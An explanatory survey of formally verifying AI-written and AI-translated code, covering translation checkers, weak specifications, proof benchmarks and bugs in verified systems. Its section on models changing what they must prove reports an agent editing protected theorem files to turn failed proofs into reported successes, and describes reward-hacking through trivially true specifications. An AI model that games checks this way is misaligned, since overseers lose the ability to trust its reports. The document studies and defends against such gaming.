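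| Cause of the wrong verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model hallucinated | 30 |
| It missed an input that reveals a difference | 10 |
| It relied on an input that can't occur in the project | 7 |
| It applied too strict a definition of equivalence | 6 |
| Other | 4 |

The 72.8% agreement rate does not measure accuracy, because MatchFixAgent and the project's tests also agree when both miss an input that exposes a difference. Reviewers checked only the disagreements, and only whether the "not equivalent" verdict was right. MatchFixAgent seems more useful for finding and fixing errors. It repaired 134 of 265 faulty translations, compared with 49 for earlier tools, although "repaired" usually means that the project's tests now pass.

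These experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but even a better model's verdict would be an opinion that no proof kernel has checked.

### VERT: from random tests to a verifier

VERT avoids comparing programs in two different languages by creating a reference program in Rust. It compiles the original C, C++ or Go program to WebAssembly, a low-level language that web browsers can run, and a fixed program turns the result into Rust. This Rust is almost unreadable, but it should behave like the original. A language model separately writes a readable version, and VERT compares the two Rust versions on random inputs. If they agree, a verifier called Kani checks them up to a limited number of loop iterations, then tries to show that no loop can run past that limit, which would make the check complete.

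With Claude 2, 54% of 1,394 short programs passed the random tests and 42% passed the bounded check. Only 43 programs, about 3%, passed the complete check. Each check had a two-minute limit, so more programs might have passed with more time. Even the complete check considers lists only up to the length used in a sample call, so it can miss an error that appears only in longer lists.

An unchecked translation can also undermine a proof about the original program. In *LLM-Assisted Translation and Bounded Model Checking of Python Code*, Shivaji, Lobakhina and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate Python into C, then run a bounded model checker on the C code. Their system found all the bugs they had planted in 23 Python programs. But if the language model mistranslates a program, a clean result from the checker applies only to the C version.

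### R2C2: machine-checked proofs from C to Rust

*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, November 2026) presents R2C2, a tool that proves translations correct for any number of loop iterations. R2C2 compiles the C and Rust programs to LLVM's intermediate language, which gives them a common semantics. AI agents write the part of the proof that is specific to each program, and Rocq's proof kernel checks it.

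To deal with different data layouts, the proof relates both programs to the same abstract value. One example is a function that checks a list for duplicates by sorting a copy and comparing neighbours. For the list 4, 7, 4, the steps are:

| Step | C program | Rust program | List in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Uses a local array | Uses a Vec | 4, 7, 4 |
| Sort | Passes pointers to the start and end | Passes a pointer and a length | 4, 4, 7 |
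| Compare neighbours | Compares items i and i − 1 | Compares a window of two items starting at i − 1 | 4, 4, 7 |

The first two items are equal, so both programs return "true". The proof covers any list. It uses a description of each library's sort function, which guarantees that the output contains the input's items in sorted order, and the invariant that C's index is one ahead of the start of Rust's window.

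Kim and colleagues had a language model translate 519 C programs averaging 13.3 lines. R2C2 proved 486 translations correct, reported counterexamples for 26 and failed on seven because they used unsupported features. The average cost was $2.91 and the average time was 23 minutes, though a program with three nested loops took more than five hours.

Only three of the counterexamples were genuine. In one, the C program stores the length of a text as a 32-bit number. If the text has 2³² + 3 characters, the number wraps to 3, so the C program processes three characters and finishes normally. The Rust version makes an array of the same small size but goes through the whole text, so it runs off the end of the array and stops with an error. Few testers would try a text of more than four billion characters. The other two translations replaced `calloc` with `vec!`, so they behave differently from the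 C versions when memory runs out, which many developers would accept.

The 23 false alarms came from comparing compiled programs. In most of them, a signed number overflows in the C source, which is undefined behaviour. The C compiler had turned the overflow into ordinary wrapping, and R2C2 checked the Rust version against that behaviour. A person has to sort such cases from real errors.

VERT also reported counterexamples for 120 of the translations that R2C2 proved correct. None of these counterexamples was genuine, and many used impossible inputs, such as an array paired with the wrong length.

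R2C2's results depend on its semantics of LLVM's language and its descriptions of 49 Rust library functions being correct. Someone also has to state which inputs are permitted, for example that a number is never negative, and the researchers did this by hand for every program.

### Small programs inside Linux

Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) translated 115 real eBPF programs from C to Rust. Linux runs eBPF programs inside its operating-system kernel to monitor the system or filter network traffic, and it accepts them only if they are sure to finish. The researchers' tool, Heimdall, can therefore follow every path through the compiled C and Rust versions. It then uses Z3 to compare their results, stored data and reported events.

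Heimdall proved 109 of the 115 translations equivalent, assuming that every call to a helper function in the operating-system kernel succeeds and that uninitialised memory contains zeros. Dasu and colleagues added these assumptions because the Rust versions often handle failed calls and uninitialised memory better than the C originals. One C program, which records the commands that users type, sent out an 84-byte record without clearing it first, and the leftover bytes revealed secret memory addresses. The Rust version fills the record with zeros, so the check would have rejected it without the second assumption. Because of the first assumption, the proofs don't cover what happens when a helper call fails.

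A counterexample shows that two programs differ but not which one is wrong. Another C program cut off command names after eight bytes because it used the size of a pointer instead of the size of the 16-byte name. The Rust version returned the full name. Heimdall uses a language model to assess whether such a difference is a bug in the original, and a developer can then review the answer. The researchers found nine bugs in the C programs this way, and the programs' developers have fixed eight.

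Heimdall also shows that successful compilation is weak evidence of equivalence. On 51 of the programs, four coding agents working without Heimdall always produced Rust that compiled, but each produced equivalent translations for only 6 to 11 programs. Some of the other translations differed from the originals only in how they stored their data. With feedback from Heimdall's checks, the best agent produced equivalent translations for 50 programs.

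### How much of a large codebase has a proof

No large translated application in these studies has a proof that it matches the original. In Oxidizer's largest project, 68% of the functions agreed with the Go versions on recorded tests, and none has been proved equivalent. The proofs cover programs of at most a few hundred lines. The largest program in R2C2's evaluation was a 312-line image library. The proofs for reading and writing files took 12.6 and 7 hours, respectively.

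Heimdall comes closest to covering a large codebase. One collection in its evaluation contains 57 eBPF programs totaling about 10,000 lines, and Heimdall proved all but one of the translations under its two conditions. But these are separate programs, so no proof covered thousands of lines that depend on one another.

R2C2's limits on the code it can check may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. If its proofs took time in proportion to program length, which is optimistic, 10,000 lines would take about a month on one machine. But R2C2 doesn't support recursive data structures, such as linked lists and trees, and it handles only one public function at a time. Its model of file access also requires both programs to read a file in the same number of steps. Large applications rarely meet these restrictions, so a company that translates one today has to rely on tests for most of the code.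 It could use proofs for small, self-contained functions where a mistake would be especially dangerous, such as those that process data from untrusted sources.

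## What is proved when there is no reference program?

When a developer asks a language model in plain English for a new program, there is no old program to serve as the reference, as there can be when a company translates C into Rust. A proof therefore has to compare the code with a specification that somebody writes for the purpose. The specification usually has a *precondition*, which defines the permitted inputs, and a *postcondition*, which defines the correct outputs for each of them. If the language model writes both the specification and the code, a proof shows only that the two agree with each other.

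### Three attempts to specify sorting

Suppose the request is to sort a list of numbers. An obvious postcondition is that the output is in order, with no number smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this postcondition, because an empty list has nothing out of order.

A correct specification of sorting requires the output to be an ordered rearrangement of the input, which keeps every number as many times as it occurred. Requiring only an ordered output with the same set of numbers as the input would rule out the empty list, but it would let a program drop repeated numbers, because a set doesn't record how often each number occurs.

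| Postcondition | Outputs allowed for the input [1, 1, 2] |
|---|---|
| In order | [ ], [5], [1, 1, 2] and infinitely many others |
| In order, with the same set of numbers | [1, 2], [1, 1, 2], [1, 2, 2] and infinitely many others |
| An ordered rearrangement of the input | [1, 1, 2] |

Any program proved to satisfy the last postcondition sorts correctly, whatever algorithm it uses.

### How specifications go wrong

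The first two postconditions are *too weak*, because they allow wrong outputs. Language models make the same kind of mistake, and *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) describes several examples. In one programming problem, the two numbers in each pair must have no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3 Codex's specification checked only that they were not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3.

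A postcondition that is *too strong* rejects correct outputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one for another problem in the same collection. Such an error is a nuisance but fairly safe, because the proof of a correct program will fail and the developer will notice that something is wrong. A precondition that is too strong is more dangerous. If the precondition for sorting requires all the numbers to be different, the proof doesn't cover [1, 1, 2], and the program may do anything when given that list.

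A specification is *contradictory* if some permitted input has no acceptable output. For example, it might require a program to rearrange any list of numbers so that each number is larger than the one before. No rearrangement of [1, 1, 2] qualifies, so no program can satisfy the specification. A *vacuous* specification permits no inputs, for example because it requires a list with fewer than zero items. Every program satisfies it because there is no input on which a program could fail.

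One specification can have several faults. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a specification that a language model wrote for a Java function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. The precondition excluded valid characters such as "+". The postcondition covered only lowercase letters and required only that the result be a capital letter, so a function that turned "b" into "Q" would have passed. A verifier accepted the real function against this specification because the function does return a capital letter for a lowercase one.

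### Testing the specification

A successful proof can't reveal that a specification is too weak, since a weaker specification is easier to satisfy. Somebody has to test the specification separately.

The simplest way to check a specification is to run it on examples. For sorting, a tester could supply the input [1, 1, 2] and check that the specification accepts the output [1, 1, 2] and rejects [ ] and [1, 2, 2]. The wrong outputs matter most, because even a very weak specification accepts the right one. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) shows several postconditions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for the same function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny verified the function against each postcondition, but the examples exposed the wrong ones.

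Some specifications can't be run directly, for instance because they make a claim about infinitely many numbers. For 3,037 programming problems, *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives each postcondition a second version that a computer can run, and proves in Lean that the two versions agree on all valid inputs. Attempting the proofs exposed errors in 31 problems that had already passed the examples and a review by language models. But both versions can be wrong in the same way. An expert who reviewed 300 of the problems found nine in which the two versions shared a misunderstanding.

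Another method is to change the program and see whether the proof fails. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) presents a tool that makes many small changes to a Dafny program and tries to verify each altered version. If an altered program passes, either the change made no difference to its results or the specification is too weak. Amaral ran the tool on 794 real programs, examined some of the altered versions that passed, and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

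*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) determines which explanation is right by running the original and altered programs on the same inputs. One example program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its specification required only that the answer not be negative. The tool replaced the whole program with one that always returns 0, and Dafny verified the replacement. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462.

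One can also try to prove that the specification allows only one output for each input. Silva and colleagues use Dafny to try to prove that any two results for the same input are equal, given only what the specification guarantees about them. For sorting, the proof succeeds if the specification requires "an ordered rearrangement" of the input, because a list has only one ordered rearrangement. It fails if the specification requires "the same set of numbers", which allows both [1, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 2] for the same input.

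Silva and colleagues applied these methods to 3,910 functions that Dafny had already verified. For 3,323 of them (85%), the specification also allowed a different output on some input. Most of those specifications came from language models, but people sometimes miss the problem too. In a smaller collection labelled by human annotators, 51 of 218 specifications allowed more than one output, and the annotators had labelled 19 of the 51 as strong.

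A specification that allows more than one output isn't always faulty. Someone who asks for the numbers that appear in only one of two lists may not care about their order. A specification that fixes the order would then be too strong, and the uniqueness test would reject the better specification, which allows any order.

### VeriEquivBench and its equivalence score

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses the uniqueness test to grade language models. Of its 2,389 problems, 2,174 come from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and Claude Sonnet 4 generated the other 215 by combining topics. The model being tested writes both a Dafny program and its specification, so grading doesn't require a correct specification for comparison.

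The model's answer earns the *equivalence score* only if two proofs succeed. One shows that the program satisfies the specification, and the other shows that the specification allows no result except the program's. Suppose a program returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, and its postcondition requires only that the result be at least a. For a = 3 and b = 5, the program returns 5, but the postcondition also allows 4, so the second proof fails and the answer earns no score.

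A pass is reliable, but a failure may only mean that Dafny couldn't find a proof. In Silva and colleagues' collection, 587 specifications allow exactly one output. The VeriEquivBench check confirmed 453 of them, and Silva and colleagues' version of the check confirmed 515.

A model can also earn the score with a program that doesn't do what the user wanted. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, the request is to count the ways of arranging players in a chess tournament. The model's program computes 2ⁿ⁻¹ for n players, the number of possible results once the arrangement is fixed, and the program's specification requires that value. For four players, the program returns 8, but the number of arrangements is 24 if every order counts, or 3 if swapping the two sides of a match makes no difference.

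Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second step, in which one language model translates the specification back into English and another compares the result with the original request. With four attempts per problem, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 76% of an older benchmark, CloverBench, but none of the newly invented problems. GPT-5 received the equivalence score most often on the new problems, at 2.65%, and many of its successful answers had simplified the task. Newer models do much better on similar tasks than these models from 2025.

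VeriEquivBench also supplies two specifications for each problem, one labelled strong and the other weak, but the labels record only which step of an automatic process produced each one. Silva and colleagues checked 359 of the strong specifications and found that 252 allowed more than one output. Zeng and colleagues had language models compare the strong specifications with the original descriptions and ran the specifications against tests, but confirmed fewer than 8% of them with their own equivalence score.

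### How well models write code with proofs

*VERINA* (2025), by Ye, Yan and colleagues, has 189 Lean problems and can test each stage separately, from writing the specification to proving the code. *CLEVER* (2025), by Thakur, Lee and colleagues, has 161 Lean problems adapted from an older set of Python exercises. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, covers vericoding (writing code together with a proof) in Lean, Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust. *Vero* (2026), by Ye, Lou and colleagues, tests models on 43 multi-module Lean projects.

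| Task | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Verina, write the specification | AuXSpec-27B | 84.5% on the first attempt |
| Verina, write the specification | Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% on the first attempt |
| Verina, write code and proof for a given specification | Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.6% |
| CLEVER, write specification, code and proof | Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.2% of 157 usable problems |
| Vericoding, 157 problems from Verina in Dafny | GPT-5 | 76.4% |
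| Vericoding, the same problems in Verus | GPT-5 | 30.7% |
| Vero, write code and proofs for a whole project | Best of four configurations | 27 of 43 projects |

AuXSpec-27B is a fairly small model that Wang and colleagues trained to write specifications. Its score and Claude Opus 5's come from running examples, which doesn't prove that a specification is right. The vericoding scores are more than a year old, but the gap between Dafny and Verus shows how much a result can depend on the verifier. In Vero, the best model proved nothing on the hardest projects, which need facts that hold across several modules.

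The Verina score for code and proof comes from *P³* (2026), which also warns that a model can satisfy some of Verina's specifications with a program far too slow to use, because they set no limit on running time. For example, a sorting program could try every rearrangement of the list until it found one in order. A list of 20 numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements, but a proof that the program sorts would still be correct.

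### Mistakes in half of CLEVER's specifications

In the original 2025 evaluation of CLEVER, the best systems completed only one of the 161 problems. The newer score comes from *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), which used three AI agents to audit the benchmark and concluded that 80 of its 161 human-written reference specifications were wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding.

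Many of the mistakes were small slips in logic. Fifteen specifications used "and" where they needed "if ... then". For example, suppose a function should return the largest number in a list if the list isn't empty. If the specification requires that the list isn't empty *and* that the output is its largest number, no output is acceptable for an empty list. Twelve others lacked parentheses, so Lean grouped the conditions incorrectly. Twenty-one described the wrong task.

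Proving code correct exposed only about half of these mistakes. On 34 of the faulty problems, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program and proved that it satisfied the specification, usually without any sign that the specification was wrong. The agents found more mistakes by writing their own specification from the English description and trying to prove it equivalent to the reference specification.

That comparison can also fail when neither side is wrong. On 13 problems, the reference was sound, but the models' specifications followed another reasonable reading of the description. English descriptions leave many such choices open. For example, one description requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy, but it is unclear whether 3-5-2026 is acceptable.

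CLEVER's own rules require a model's specification to match the reference, and under those rules Opus 4.6 completed at most 59 problems. The 96.2% in the table allows any reasonable reading of a problem. This is a fairer measure of skill but a less strict one, because the agents themselves judged which readings were reasonable. The researchers did inspect Opus 4.6's judgements.

### Models that change what they have to prove

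An AI agent that can't prove a theorem may change it instead. In early runs of the CLEVER audit, Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of the Lean file that it had been told to leave alone. It added an assumption to the theorem or rewrote the specification. Some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes. Sosso and colleagues then had a program compare those parts with the original, restore them if they had changed, and tell the model to try again.

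Vero's grader copies only the permitted parts of a model's answer into a fresh copy of the project. It rejects proofs that rely on new axioms, and a simple program and a language model check for subtler tricks. Vero also lets agents object to a specification by proving that no program could satisfy it. Such proofs exposed several errors while Ye and colleagues were building the benchmark.

Training can encourage the same behaviour. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications for existing programs, and part of the reward is for passing the verifier. The postcondition "true" always passes because every output satisfies it, and the precondition "false" always passes because it permits no input. A model could score better with one of these than with a serious attempt that fails verification, and so might learn to produce them. To prevent this, *SpecRL* gives no reward for either, or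 for answers that change the program or make the verifier assume something without proof.

A valid proof of equivalence can be worthless if equivalence is badly defined. CLEVER treats two specifications as equivalent if every program that satisfies one also satisfies the other. Two specifications that no program can satisfy are therefore equivalent, even if one describes sorting and the other describes addition. Opus 4.6 proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications separately for each input and output, or requiring a working program for each specification.

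A specification can also repeat the algorithm instead of describing the result. If a model misreads the request and writes the same wrong calculation as both the program and the specification, the proof will succeed. Wang and colleagues use language models to reject such specifications, and CLEVER states many of its specifications in a form that can't be run as a program.

CLEVER's main protection is requiring a model's code to satisfy a hidden reference specification rather than the model's own. A developer with a new request has no such reference, so somebody still has to decide whether the specification matches what the developer wanted.

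### Is a specification easier to review than code?

The case for reviewing the specification instead of the code is strong for a task like sorting. The specification, "an ordered rearrangement of the input", fits on one line and stays the same if a language model replaces a simple sorting program with a long, fast one. The reviewer doesn't have to follow the algorithm or think about whether it fails on rare inputs. People also seem able to review specifications in practice. After Wang and colleagues' 300 test problems had passed all the automatic checks, one of the researchers read them and found errors in 21. A later proof attempt exposed one more that the review had missed.

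The opposing view is that a specification only moves the difficulty to getting the specification right. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that nobody can measure human intent directly, so every test or other check only approximates it. CLEVER supports this view because half of its specifications were wrong, even though they were short and people wrote them carefully.

For tasks with many rules, the specification can be as hard to read as the program. One task in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark is to check whether a visitor walked through a museum along connected rooms and passed certain checkpoints in the required order. They present a specification of several dozen lines as a good one for this task. For each pair of checkpoints, it requires some visit to the earlier one to come before some visit to the later one. This condition is too weak, though the error is easy to miss. Suppose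 the checkpoints are rooms 1, 2 and 3, in that order, and the visitor goes through rooms 2, 1, 3 and 2. Every pair passes, because room 1 comes before room 3 and the second visit to room 2, and the first visit to room 2 comes before room 3. The specification therefore requires the program to call this path valid, even though the visitor never goes through 1, then 2, then 3.

The uniqueness test can't find this mistake, because the specification allows exactly one answer for the path. Translating the specification into English might not help either. When Grok 4 translated a version that lacked the rule about connected rooms, it wrote that the path must contain the exact sequence of checkpoints, which is what the user wanted but not what the formula requires.

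In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Shuvendu Lahiri calls the gap between what users want and what they formally state the bottleneck for reliable AI-written code. He reports that developers make fewer mistakes on benchmark problems when a tool works out the specification with them. For the museum, such a tool could ask whether the path 2, 1, 3, 2 should count as valid, which someone who can't read the formula could still answer.

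## How have verified programs failed in use?

A program with a valid proof can fail because its specification is wrong, unverified code next to the proved part has a bug, the runtime or hardware underneath misbehaves, or the verification tools accept something they should reject. CompCert's bugs were mostly in the unverified code at the compiler's two ends, and seL4's cache bug involved the hardware beneath the proved code. Other examples come from a compression library, three distributed systems, the Wi-Fi standard and a cryptographic library.

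### lean-zip: a proved library and two bugs

Countless programs compress data with zlib, a library written in C. In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, had AI agents write a version in Lean and prove theorems about it. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura, Lean's chief architect, reports that the agents ran on Claude, with no special training in theorem proving and little human guidance. The main theorem about the new library, lean-zip, covers every compression level:

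decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The proof applies only to inputs smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes, or one gigabyte, although the file format has no such limit. The agents chose the limit so they could complete the proof, and de Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes an attempt in April 2026 to break lean-zip with a second Claude agent. The blogger deleted the theorems and documentation so that signs of verification wouldn't lead the agent to give up early. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 executions. It also wrote 48 files modelled on past attacks on zlib. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

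One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which the agents had proved nothing about. A ZIP file records the compressed size of each item, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the recorded size first.

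The other bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, using the first 24 for information about the array. If the size given in the archive is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, too few even for the information about the array, and lets the program write up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes there. Writing past the end of reserved memory can let an attacker take over a program.

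When kirancodes wrote about the runtime bug, it was in every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending. According to the post, it affects any Lean 4 program that creates a byte array, though an attacker would also need a way to choose the array's size. In lean-zip, the archive reader let an attacker choose it, so one missing check exposed both bugs. Other languages with strong guarantees have the same weakness. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports memory errors in Rust's core and standard libraries, some of which can cause undefined behaviour in programs that use only the safe part of the language.

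The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but it isn't mainly evidence for the theorem. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program, with or without theorems about what the program computes, and the agent itself credited Lean's type system. The theorem is also about whether lean-zip's output is correct, while the agent's tools look for crashes and memory errors and would not normally detect wrong output.

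### What a round-trip theorem leaves open

The round-trip theorem, which says that decompressing compressed data returns the original, would still hold if "compress" and "decompress" both returned their input unchanged and nothing got smaller. ImperialViolet (2026) argues that once a theorem's statement is right, only the existence of the proof matters in principle. Here the proof is valid, but the statement leaves out most of what people want from a compression library.

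A zlib file ends with a checksum, a number calculated from the data that lets a program detect damage. The theorem would still hold if both functions calculated the checksum wrongly in the same way. In that case, lean-zip would read its own files correctly, but other programs would reject them. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip has compressed itself, not files from other programs or files that an attacker has written by hand.

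lean-zip does have more behind it than this one theorem. The agents proved similar round trips for gzip and for raw DEFLATE, the compression method inside both formats, but functions that change nothing would satisfy those too. kirancodes also mentions proofs about checksums and Huffman codes, which give common symbols shorter codes. Neither post describes a theorem that ties the decompressor to the published standard. The main evidence on that point is that lean-zip passed zlib's own test suite. De Moura says this confirmed that the two libraries behave equivalently, which is more than a test suite can confirm.

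A theorem can guarantee more than a round trip. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Anthropic used its model to prove that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, which defines the zlib format. Functions that return their input unchanged would fail that check. Before language models could write round-trip proofs, Senjak (2018) had proved in *An Implementation of Deflate in Coq* that a compressor and decompressor for DEFLATE are inverse to each other.

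### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several servers, and the copies must stay consistent even if some servers crash or the network loses messages. The protocols for this are hard to implement, so researchers have built versions with machine-checked proofs. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three of these verified systems. They read the code and the specifications, disturbed the network and the file system with a fuzzer, and checked whether bugs found in one system, or in unverified systems, also appeared in the others.

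They found 16 bugs. Most were in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk.

| System | Specification | Shim layer | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Verdi | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 3 | 0 |

None of the 16 bugs was a mistake in how the verified code implemented its protocol. The interface code and specifications where bugs turned up were usually only a few hundred lines long.

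Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make a server crash or hang. Others made a server return wrong answers. Verdi's server used line breaks to separate commands but did not stop clients from putting line breaks inside a key. A client could therefore send one request that the server treated as two. The server then sent one reply too many, so each later request received the answer to the previous one.

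Verdi could also lose data. After every 1,000 events, it saved a full copy of its state to disk, but it erased the old copy before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps left neither copy. Researchers at MIT had proved that the file system FSCQ would not lose saved data in a crash, but in 2018 researchers at the University of Texas at Austin found that it could, even after a program had called fdatasync, a command to write a file's contents to disk. The bug was in unverified code that connected FSCQ's Haskell program to C.

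One Verdi crash happened inside a proved function. If a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind, another server had to list everything the first had missed. The function that built the list called itself once per entry and ran out of stack space. Its proof was correct but assumed unlimited memory. The recovering server could crash the others one after another this way and bring down the whole system.

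### A specification and a build tool that let errors through

IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and clients resend requests when they get no reply, so a server has to recognise duplicates. IronFleet's server did this, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. If a counter stands at 5 and the message "add 1" arrives twice, the altered server can return 7 instead of 6.

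IronFleet's developers did not accept that this was a bug. They said they knew about the omission and that the application running on the server could remove duplicates. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear. Someone who had read only that IronFleet was "verified" could easily have assumed that it removed duplicates itself.

The problems in IronFleet's tools were worse, because they could hide any mistake. Its build tool ran the Dafny verifier on each file and read its output. If the solver Z3 crashed, Dafny first printed a line with the number of errors found, which could be zero, and then a line saying that the prover had died. The build tool stopped reading after the first line and reported success. IronFleet came with a 64-bit copy of Z3 but 32-bit versions of the libraries it needed, so Z3 did crash. As a result, the build tool accepted and compiled a program that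 asserted "false".

Another bug made Dafny report that files were verified when the user had interrupted the check. Neither bug was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. Lean's proof kernel has also had bugs, which are more worrying because everything else depends on the kernel. A simple way to catch many such bugs is to check that the verifier rejects a program that is certainly wrong. Fonseca and colleagues included checks of this kind in a set of testing tools that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

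### WPA2: a secret key used twice

The proofs about WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks, concerned a protocol's design rather than a program. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a key. Researchers had proved that the key stays secret and that each side confirms the other's identity. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that attackers could decrypt traffic even though both of these properties held.

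The device installs the key when it receives the third message. If an attacker blocks the device's reply, the access point sends the third message again, and the device installs the same key again, which resets the counter that numbers the packets. WPA2 combines each packet with a stream of bits calculated from the key and the packet's number, so two packets with the same number get the same bits.

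Suppose the bits are 0110. A packet 1010 becomes 1010 ⊕ 0110 = 1100, and a later packet 0011 becomes 0011 ⊕ 0110 = 0101. An attacker who sees both results can combine them:

1100 ⊕ 0101 = 1001 = 1010 ⊕ 0011

The key bits cancel out, leaving 1001, the XOR of the two packets. Many packets have predictable contents, so the attacker can often guess the first one. If it is 1010, then 1001 ⊕ 1010 gives 0011, the second packet. The attacker never learns the key, so the theorem about secrecy is still true. The proofs did not model key installation, so they could not require that the key be installed only once.

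### The dispute over libcrux

A similar counter caused a vulnerability in hpke-rs, an encryption library written in Rust. The 32-bit counter returned to 0 after 4,294,967,296 messages, which made the library repeat the one-time numbers that encryption depends on. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports this and 12 other vulnerabilities in hpke-rs and libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library. The company Cryspen maintains both. Nine of the vulnerabilities were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs.

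In February 2026, Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan replied to the first reports with *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He accepts that libcrux had bugs, including one he had introduced himself in code that his test machines never ran. He argues that bugs normally turn up in unverified wrappers and platform-specific code, while the large verified parts stay free of them. He writes that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

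*We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, describes three faults in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, the standardised form of Kyber. One concerns rounding. ML-KEM shrinks numbers to d bits and later expands them. To expand x, the standard requires 3329·x / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. Programmers usually do this by adding half of the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before they divide and round down. The specification instead added 1664, which is half of 3329, rounded down, and is correct only for the shrinking step, where 3329 is the divisor.

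For d = 1 and x = 0, the right answer is (0 + 1) / 2, which rounds down to 0, but the specification gives (0 + 1664) / 2 = 832. The specification was plainly wrong, although Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error when it says that the specification disagrees with the right answer on every input at all five values of d that it lists. For d = 11 and x = 0, both give 0.

The Rust code that people ran was right, but the specification was wrong. A proof that the code matched the specification should have failed and revealed the mistake, but the project's build settings made the verifier accept that module without checking it.

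Unchecked proofs also explain how a false lemma survived. The lemma, for a libcrux function that unpacks 12-bit numbers, stated that each number fits in a single bit. Somebody had apparently copied it from the function for 1-bit numbers. The default settings skipped slow modules, including the one containing this lemma, and Symbolic Software found no automatic run that turned the check on. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module as fully verified, and Bhargavan had written that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. His account conflicts with Symbolic Software's, which is more specific because it identifies the settings responsible.

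Symbolic Software sells cryptographic audits and later released its own competitor to hpke-rs, so it is not neutral. But anyone can check its arithmetic, and Bhargavan's reply also announced that Cryspen was rewriting its documentation to state more precisely what it had verified. Kobeissi compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The two projects differed in how carefully they documented the limits of their proofs and in whether they ran the proofs automatically.

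Cryspen's proofs rely on hax, a program that translates Rust into F\*, the language the verifier works in. In a later paper, *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) identifies three kinds of gap between the Rust code and its translation. To demonstrate them, he wrote insecure versions of four cryptographic algorithms. According to Symbolic Software (2026), each one compiles, passes the usual tests and goes through hax without a warning, but its translation differs from the Rust code in a way that matters for security. A malicious author, whether a person or a language model, could do the same if nobody compared the translation with the original. Kobeissi planted these flaws himself, so they aren't evidence that libcrux contains any.

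### How often the proved part failed

In most of these cases, the proved code satisfied its theorem. Yang and colleagues found no wrong translations in CompCert's proved passes, and lean-zip and the three distributed systems had no known errors in their proved properties. Fonseca and colleagues' explanation is that one programming mistake is enough to make ordinary code fail, but proved code violates its theorem only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides the first.

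Such pairs of mistakes do occur. HACL\*, an older cryptographic library that Bhargavan helped build, has been in use since 2017, including in Firefox and Linux. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified code, from which a tool generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Twice in nine years, they found an error in a specification and had to change the code as well as the proof, so the proved code had presumably been wrong too. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that come with the library.

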